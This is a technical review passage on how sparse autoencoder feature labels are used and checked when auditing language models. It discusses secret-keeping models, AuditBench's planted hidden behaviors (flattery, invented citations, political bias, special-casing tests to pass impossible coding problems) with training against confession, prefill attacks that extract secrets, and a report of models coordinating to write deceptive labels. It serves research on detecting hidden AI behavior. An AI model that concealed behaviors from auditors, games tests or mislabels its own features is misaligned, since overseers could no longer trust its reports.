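The auditor was a small model, Gemma 3 4B or Llama 3.1 8B. It saw one exchange with the secret-keeper, along with the labels of up to 200 features or the tokens closest to those features' directions. On ordinary prompts, the SAE information raised its success rate in most settings over the exchange alone. The same information taken from the original model didn't help and sometimes made the guesses worse. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original Llama model can partly decode by itself. So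 the useful information came from the fine-tuned models' activations, and the inherited dictionaries captured it.

The auditor generally did better with tokens than with labels. Cywiński and colleagues explain that tokens are more direct evidence for a secret such as a word or a gender, while labels are broader and vary in quality. For the secret "gold", a token list might contain the word itself, while a label could easily be "precious materials".

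Methods that don't look inside the model worked better still. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model finish it. If the answer begins with "My secret is:", the most natural continuation may be the secret. On prompts that asked for the secret directly, prefill attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the encoded instruction. Information from the SAE also helped on these prompts, but less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. Almost nothing worked for the secret word.

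The setup made the task easier for the SAE method in two ways. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and the researchers took activations from places where they expected to find it, such as first-person pronouns in the user's message for the gender models. A real auditor might not know what kind of secret to look for or where to find it. The training data also affected the results. In an earlier draft, the researchers had not mixed unrelated chats into the training data for the two Gemma models, and methods that use model internals worked unrealistically well on the secret-word model.

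### An agent with a tool that returns labels

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the auditor a harder task, in which it doesn't know what kind of secret to expect. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that show it or on documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods.

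The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and, depending on the experiment, use one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviors, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Their SAE tool relies on labels at three points. It runs the target on 50 fixed prompts and takes the 50 most active features at each token, using Goodfire's dictionary and labels. Claude Haiku then removes features whose labels describe grammar or other low-level patterns, and scores how well the remaining labels at each token fit together. The tool drops tokens with low scores, and the agent reads what is left. The tool can therefore discard a feature with a misleading label before the agent sees it. A feature like 30277, with its unrelated subjects, could be lost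 this way.

With chat alone, the agent found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which uses another model to write many text fragments that the target then continues outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%. A similar tool for prefill attacks reached 51.6%. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the SAE tool provided little benefit for any type of target. On the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five tools that use model internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools.

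The labels helped a lot with one of the models that are skeptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific laws. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool returned labels about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked the model about AI policy until the bias showed. Labels are useful for deciding where to look, and the agent used them that way here, taking its evidence from the model's own answers. Three other tools did even better on this model, finding the behavior in 14 or 15 of the 16 runs. The model was also one of the 12 that the researchers had used to tune their tools, so the result may overstate how well the SAE tool works on new models.

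In another case, the tool returned a relevant label but the agent didn't use it. The hidden behavior was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only handles the test cases. The label was "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. The label only identifies a subject, so an auditor still has to guess what the model does wrong in that subject.

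AuditBench tests one limited way of using an SAE. The tool takes no input and covers only the 50 fixed prompts, so the agent can't check which features are active on a suspicious answer it has just received. One hidden behavior is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. If none of the prompts mentions such a person, the relevant features may never become active. None of the tools that use internals helped with this behavior. But the agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with a tool that has the target write the user's side of the conversation, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

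The poor result is therefore evidence against giving an agent a long list of inherited labels and hoping it will recognize the important one. It doesn't rule out ranking features by their activation on odd answers, which is how feature 30277 was found in the replication.

### Names as hypotheses in a feature atlas

Inherited labels are risky because one model's labels serve as a description of another model. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, still label features only once, but keep the labels apart from claims about the new model. They train one dictionary, the atlas, on several reference models together. When a new model arrives, they run the reference models on a text to get the atlas features' activations $\mathbf{z}(x)$, and fit a linear map $\mathbf{D}_\star$ that predicts the new model's activations from them. Whatever the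 map can't predict is the residual:

$$\mathbf{r}_\star(x) = \mathbf{h}_\star(x) - \mathbf{D}_\star\, \mathbf{z}(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_\star(x)$ is the new model's actual activation vector. A second, smaller SAE then extracts features from the residual, which should contain anything peculiar to the new model.

An atlas feature's activation comes from the reference models, so by itself it isn't evidence about the new model. Wu and Che count it as evidence only if the feature is also linked to the new model. For example, the feature may have a large weight in the map, or changing it may change the new model's behavior. Residual features inherit no names, so someone has to describe and check each one.

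A language model, the explainer, writes the names in the atlas, and Wu and Che treat each name as a hypothesis. They propose testing it on passages the explainer hasn't seen, on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, and by intervening on the feature. The experiments they report are mainly interventions.

In one of these, they looked for atlas features linked to refusal and raised the top ten. Refusals of 100 harmful requests rose from 28% to 58% in Mistral 7B and from 74% to 98% in Qwen2.5 7B. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. One of the safety features in the atlas is named "Phishing, tracking, rumor-spreading, and other deceptive or harmful requests". A reader would expect raising features of this kind to increase refusals, but would expect the same if the name were broader, such as "harmful requests". The experiment therefore confirms that the features as a group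 affect refusals, but the wording of each name remains largely untested.

Wu and Che also planted three objectives in Mistral and Qwen: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the residual features by how much more active they were on answers that showed the objective than on ordinary answers. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best such feature from an ordinary SAE trained on the new model ranked 12th on average, and the best from a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models together, ranked 9th.

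This shows that the method can locate a behavior inside a model, but not that it can discover one. The ranking requires answers that already show the objective, and anyone who reads an answer about Lunaria Mousse can name the objective without a feature dictionary. The comparison also favors the atlas, because the small residual SAE was trained on these same answers and similar ordinary ones, while the two alternatives were each trained on 400 million tokens.

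Suppressing the six most relevant residual directions together reduced the rate of planted behavior from 100% to zero. The rate fell abruptly, from 59% at a strength of −14 to 5% at −15. Ordinary answers contained no trace of the objective before or after suppression, so this result can't show that suppression left them undamaged. Wu and Che acknowledge that suppression can make answers generic, and treat it as a diagnostic test rather than a remedy.

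Their last case had no planted objective. In Qwen's residual they found a group of features that they describe as continuations about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order above individual rights. If this description is right, suppressing the features should make such arguments less common. When they did this, the share of answers on social issues that used a law-and-order framing fell from 100% to 42%. Refusals on political topics fell from 100% to 64%, and answers about mathematics, code, recipes and weather hardly changed. Suppressing a random direction of the same size on the political prompts would help rule out a general disturbance of political text as the cause.

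The finding also depends on the choice of reference models, as Wu and Che emphasize. If one of those models had used the same framing, the atlas might have absorbed it, leaving nothing unusual in the residual. Wu and Che withhold the political prompts and the passages that activate these features, partly to protect researchers with ties to countries where the topics are sensitive, so most readers cannot check the description of the features.

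## How label errors reach conclusions and which checks stop them

A wrong label does no harm until somebody relies on it, which usually happens in four steps. A search returns a feature because of its label, and an analyst selects the feature from the results, uses the label to interpret its activity, and then makes a claim about the model. Each step needs a more reliable label than the previous step. Labels that are right one time in ten can still save a lot of work in a search, but a claim such as "the model represented its answer as deceptive" needs a correct label, and readers of the claim often see no other evidence.

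### What each kind of error does

*SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains an explainer and compares its labels with Neuronpedia's, gives two examples of bad labels. One label describes web development instructions, but the feature responds to code in the Dart programming language. The other describes third-person singular verbs, but the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Text written from these labels did not activate either feature.

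Labels that are too broad, like the web development label, mostly lead to false claims that something is absent. When the feature is active, the label gives a vague but roughly correct idea of the text. But when the feature is inactive on a page of JavaScript, an analyst who trusts the label would conclude that the model detected no web development there. Labels that are too narrow mostly lead to false claims that something is present. If the neuron for "don't stop" and "can't stop" is labeled "stop after don't", it will sometimes be active on "can't stop", and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the text contains "don't".

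| Error in the label | Effect on the search | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | The feature turns up in searches for things it doesn't respond to | Inactivity looks like the absence of the concept |
| Too narrow | A search for the wider concept may miss the feature | Activity looks like a concept that isn't there |
| Wrong | The feature turns up in the wrong searches and not in the right ones | Both activity and inactivity mislead |
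| True of inputs but not of effects | The search works for finding text detectors | Claims about what the feature makes the model do may be false |
| Missing | No search finds the feature | Claims of absence overlook it |

An analyst selecting features can stop some of these errors by rejecting any feature whose passages don't fit its label. But selection can also add errors, because an analyst who reads only labels will skip relevant features whose labels are dull or misleading.

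### A search for deception features

One Gemma dictionary has 131,072 features. Suppose that 20 of them concern deception, that 70% of those 20 have labels that say so, and that 0.1% of the other features are wrongly labeled as concerning deception. A search of the labels for deception would then return 14 right features and about 131 wrong ones.

Precision and recall here describe the search rather than a single label. With $N$ features in the dictionary, $n$ of them about deception, a recall of $r$ and a mislabeling rate of $w$ among the rest, the precision is

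$$\frac{r\,n}{r\,n + w\,(N-n)} = \frac{14}{14 + 131} \approx 0.10$$

So nine out of ten results are wrong, even though only one in a thousand features outside the deception group is mislabeled, because those features outnumber the deception features by more than 6,500 to one. Better labels for the deception features would hardly help, since even 100% recall would raise precision only to 13%. Reducing the mislabeling rate for the other features from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise precision to about 52%.

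Paulo and colleagues put the price of detection on 100 passages at $588 per 100,000 features. At that price, testing all 145 results costs about 85 cents, compared with about $770 for the whole dictionary. How much this helps depends on the test. The table uses assumed pass rates of 90% for right features and 30% for wrong ones on an ordinary detection test, and 80% and 5% on a harder test with near misses.

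| Features kept | Right | Wrong | Precision | Deception features missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All search results | 14 | 131 | 10% | 6 |
| Those that pass the ordinary test | 13 | 39 | 24% | 7 |
| Those that pass the near-miss test | 11 | 7 | 63% | 9 |

Both tests raise the precision, but they also discard some correct features, and neither recovers the six features the search missed. Scoring every label in the dictionary wouldn't recover them either, because a low score shows that a label is poor but not what the label should be. An analyst could look for the missing features by ranking features by their activation on known examples of deception.

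### Active features and inactive features

Suppose an analyst sees that a feature labeled "deception" is active and concludes that the model represents deception. The conclusion holds only if the feature really concerns deception and is rarely active on anything else. One well-tested feature is enough, so the analyst can ignore the six missing ones and concentrate on testing this one.

The claim that no deception feature is active needs much more support. The dictionary must contain features for the kind of deception in question, the search must have found them, and they must activate reliably when deception occurs. Checking a shortlist can't establish the first two conditions, because it doesn't show which features are missing from the list.

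As a rough example, suppose that each lie involves exactly one of the 20 deception features, all equally likely, and that the analyst watches the 14 that the search found. If a feature activates 85% of the time when it should, close to the average that Tian and colleagues measured in a dictionary of a million features, the analyst will see activity in $0.7 \times 0.85 \approx 60\%$ of lies. Even with no false alarms, an analyst who initially thought there was a 50% chance of a lie should still put it at about 29% after seeing no activity. A lack of activity is stronger evidence against a lie if each lie activates several of the features, but it is no evidence if the dictionary has no feature for the relevant kind of deception.

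Analysts can test a claim that a concept is absent with a positive control, which checks that the features activate when the concept is known to be present. DeLeeuw and colleagues in effect ran one with their game of secret roles, and most of the deception features didn't activate when lies were told. The researchers conclude that either the labels are inaccurate or the dictionary doesn't capture what produces the lies. In both cases, the features' inactivity in another conversation would not be evidence of honesty.

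Even a feature with a good label can have arbitrary gaps. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for checking labels, describes a Gemma 2 9B feature that is active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Each feature's label can be accurate on the passages that activate it. An expert found the gap only by comparing the two features side by side.

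### Why errors may not average out

Having many features point to the same conclusion makes up for bad labels only to the extent that the label errors are independent. Suppose five features from the near-miss-tested list are all active, each with a 37% chance of not being about deception. The chance that all five labels are wrong is only 0.7% if the errors are independent, but it is still 37% if the same mistake would make all five wrong.

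Labels are likely to share mistakes because one explainer usually labels the whole dictionary with one prompt. If it labels a feature that responds to spy novels "deception", it will probably give near-duplicates of that feature the same label. Kim and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels, so shared errors may not always be accidental.

The SAE itself can cause the same kind of error in many features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, explain how with a simple model. Text that contains reasoning often includes a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", while the rest of the reasoning differs from one text to the next. Suppose the cue contributes a vector of length 1 in a fixed direction, and the varying part also has a typical length of 1 but spreads over $m$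 directions. Each of those directions then has a typical size of only $1/\sqrt{m}$. The sparsity penalty $\lambda$ takes $\lambda/2$ off every coordinate and sets the smaller ones to zero. On average, the share of the varying part's squared length that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2}$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the cue keeps 90% of its length however large $m$ is. The varying part keeps at most 48% of its length with 100 directions and at most 0.3% with 900. The SAE may therefore keep a clear feature for "wait" and almost nothing for the reasoning. The argument assumes an ideal dictionary and leaves out how SAEs are trained, so it shows only that this can happen. If it does, the features an analyst identifies as "reasoning" may be features for cue words.

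Analysts add to the problem when they choose labels that fit a story. Suppose an analyst looks at the 20 most active features on an odd answer, and each has a 5% chance of a label that sounds suspicious by accident. The chance of at least one such label is 64%. The analyst may remember that label and forget the other 19, especially if the audit began with a suspicion.

Statistical methods can control part of this problem. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features that have similar correlations with the other features but no link of their own to the outcome. The number of copies that pass a selection rule estimates how many original features passed by chance. The paper suggests that researchers could report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". That wording is too strong, because the method controls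 only the expected share of false discoveries, and any one list may contain a larger share. The method tests only whether a feature is related to a task, so a feature can pass and still have a wrong label.

### From activations to interventions

Many conclusions are about a feature's effect on the output, which even a perfect input label may not describe. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied this problem for discovery scores, which rank features by how closely their activity follows some behavior. One simple score is the correlation between a feature's activation and the probability the model gives to an answer.

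They compare these scores with the effect of changing the feature. Let $H$ be the model's activations on a prompt, $F(H)$ the log-probability of the answer, and $\Delta(H)$ the change that an intervention makes to the activations. The predicted effect, which they call the intervention attribution, is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ measures how quickly the output changes with each number in $H$. Multiplying it by the planned change and averaging over prompts estimates the effect. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the model per prompt, so it requires access to the weights.

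Guo and colleagues use a small example to show that a number inside a model can predict the output without affecting it. Their model has two internal numbers that are always equal on ordinary text, and its output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect. Nobody could discover this by watching ordinary text, because the two numbers never differ there. They also prove that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they don't vary on the observed text, the observations don't determine the size or even the sign of its effect without further assumptions about the model. The same reasoning should apply to labels written only from activating passages, although the proof is about numerical scores.

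The experiments covered one SAE for each of four models (GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and eleven tasks, such as recalling a capital city or subtracting two numbers. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed this probability, but zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example as an illustration after seeing the overall results, so it is not a typical case.

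When they set single features to zero, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of the cases with any effect. A linear regression on the feature's activity was right in only 17–35%. This is below the 50% expected from guessing because the regression often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. It did so because it used only the last token of the prompt. In three of the models, about a third of the selected features had a real predicted effect that the regression missed almost completely, mostly because those features were never active on that token.

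The researchers also used each method to select up to ten features per task, then removed each set as a group on new prompts. Removing the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than removing those chosen by correlation in every task and model. The researchers recommend using discovery scores to find candidates and testing the intervention itself before making claims about it.

In the steering tests, the gradient predicted the effect well up to a feature's highest observed activation, but at five times that level it was badly off for most features. Templeton and colleagues used ten times the maximum for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, so a gradient would predict the effects of such an experiment poorly. This study also measured effects only on the probability of one known answer, which a feature may strongly change for reasons unrelated to its label.

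### What each check catches

Analysts have several ways to test a shortlist, and no single one covers every kind of error.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the raw passages | Wrong labels, and features with no clear pattern | Labels that are too broad, and wrong claims about effects |
| Held-out and near-miss passages | Labels that are too narrow or too broad | Wrong claims about effects |
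| A second explainer | Chance mistakes by the first explainer | Mistakes that both explainers make |
| Randomly reassigned labels | Conclusions that any set of labels would support | Which particular labels are wrong |
| Steering against a matched random direction | Effects that any disturbance would cause | Whether the effect fits the label |

None of these checks finds a feature that the search missed.

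**Reading the passages** is slow for a whole dictionary of features but manageable for a shortlist. Three experts who used Kim and colleagues' system to sort 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B needed about a minute for each feature they judged by hand. At that rate, reading the passages for 145 features would take roughly two and a half hours.

Kim and colleagues compared the experts with a rule that used only thresholds, mainly on the features' average detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. The experts read only a small sample, and a classifier trained on their judgments sorted the rest, so their results also depend on the classifier. Among features whose passages had no coherent pattern, the rule marked 10% as noisy and 58% as well explained, while the experts' approach marked 67–87% as noisy. The experts' approach also accepted fewer good labels, 55–75% compared with 84% for the rule.

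The scores may also look less useful here than they are. The rule accepted features with an average score above 0.35, although chance on all three scores is 0.5. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores, this threshold is very lenient, and a higher one might have excluded more of the noisy features. One of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, supplied the correct answers, which covered only 233 features.

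It helps to read the passages before the label. One expert began with the explainers' shared description of a feature, "missing", found few passages that matched it, and rejected the label. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The same expert reversed two other judgments in this way. The two experts who started with the passages showed no such bias. This is weak evidence from three people, but the precaution takes no extra work.

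**Near-miss passages** can show that a feature responds to something simpler than its label suggests. Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into non-reasoning text, which activated 45–90% of the features across combinations. For the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and reworded reasoning text so that it no longer did.

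None of the features met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria were strict because a feature had to stay inactive when typical reasoning words appeared in other text and stay active when the reasoning was reworded. A feature that fails may still be useful for finding passages with reasoning. But the results show that activity on reasoning text is poor evidence that a feature represents reasoning. The researchers chose these features by activity rather than by label, so ranking features by activation doesn't avoid the problem.

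**A second explainer** is most useful when it reads different passages from the first. Two explainers that read the same 40 passages about spy novels could both write "deception", but their agreement would be weak evidence for that label. Van der Ben and colleagues found that changing the passages affected detection scores more than changing the explainer did. Kim and colleagues used three explainers but acknowledge that agreement among them may reflect shared biases, so they also used scores and human judgment.

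**Randomly reassigning labels** tests the whole analysis. The analyst shuffles the labels among the features, repeats the audit, and checks whether the conclusion is similar. If the shuffled labels also lead to a convincing account of deception, the original account is weak evidence. Paulo and colleagues used shuffled labels as a baseline for their scores, but the method would work just as well for testing an auditing agent that reads labels.

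A related control replaces the SAE features with directions from a random dictionary. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, used this control when testing whether features could be given concept names that hold up. On the standard test, 46% of SAE features passed, compared with 20% of random directions. On a harder test, the figures were 25% and 4%. SAE features were therefore only about twice as likely as random directions to pass the standard test, but about six times as likely to pass the harder one. Without the control, the standard test would have seemed the more favorable result for SAEs, because more of their features passed it.

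**Steering against a random direction** serves the same purpose for claims about effects. If raising a "deception" feature changes how often a model lies, the analyst should also steer with random directions that disturb the text to a similar degree. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) applies this check to attempts to stop models from revealing personal information. Its random controls produce equally coherent text, because a model that writes incoherently will also reveal fewer email addresses.

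A feature can have a larger effect than such a control and still have the wrong label. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), interventions on selected features changed a model's preference between right and wrong answers in multiple-choice tests more than interventions on random active features did. But 26 of the 55 selected features had tags linking them to surface artifacts or particular content. The effects also varied with prompt format and answer order, and the model rarely changed its answer. Testing a label requires predicting the effect from it in advance and trying several strengths, because a feature's effect can change with strength, as the steering grids for disclaimer features showed.

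### Few studies measure the effect on conclusions

Most research on label quality measures only whether labels predict activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) is one of the few exceptions. It trained models to describe features, using Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers. The researchers then examined by hand 100 of the new descriptions that a judge model had scored zero, to find out what had gone wrong.

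| Cause of the zero score | Share |
|---|---|
| Poor Neuronpedia label | 43.5% |
| Mistake by the judge | 11% |
| Feature too rarely active to describe well | 18% |
| Mistake by the trained explainer | about 27% |

More than half of the zeros in the sample were not the explainer's failures. One feature, for example, responds to phrases such as "rather than". The explainer described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, but scored zero because Neuronpedia's label was about computational processes. The sample included only zeros, so it doesn't show how often a poor label made a bad description look correct.

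Cywiński and colleagues' experiments with secret-keeping models come closer to an audit, since the auditor's success depended partly on whether it received labels or tokens. But a correct label can be too vague to reveal a secret, so the difference in success doesn't measure label errors alone.

To test directly how label errors affect conclusions, researchers could give groups of auditors the same model and feature activations, but with original, corrected or shuffled labels, and count the false conclusions each group reached. AuditBench would suit this test because its 56 models have known hidden behaviors. None of the studies discussed here made that comparison, so it is unclear how many false conclusions come from bad labels and how many an auditor would have reached anyway.
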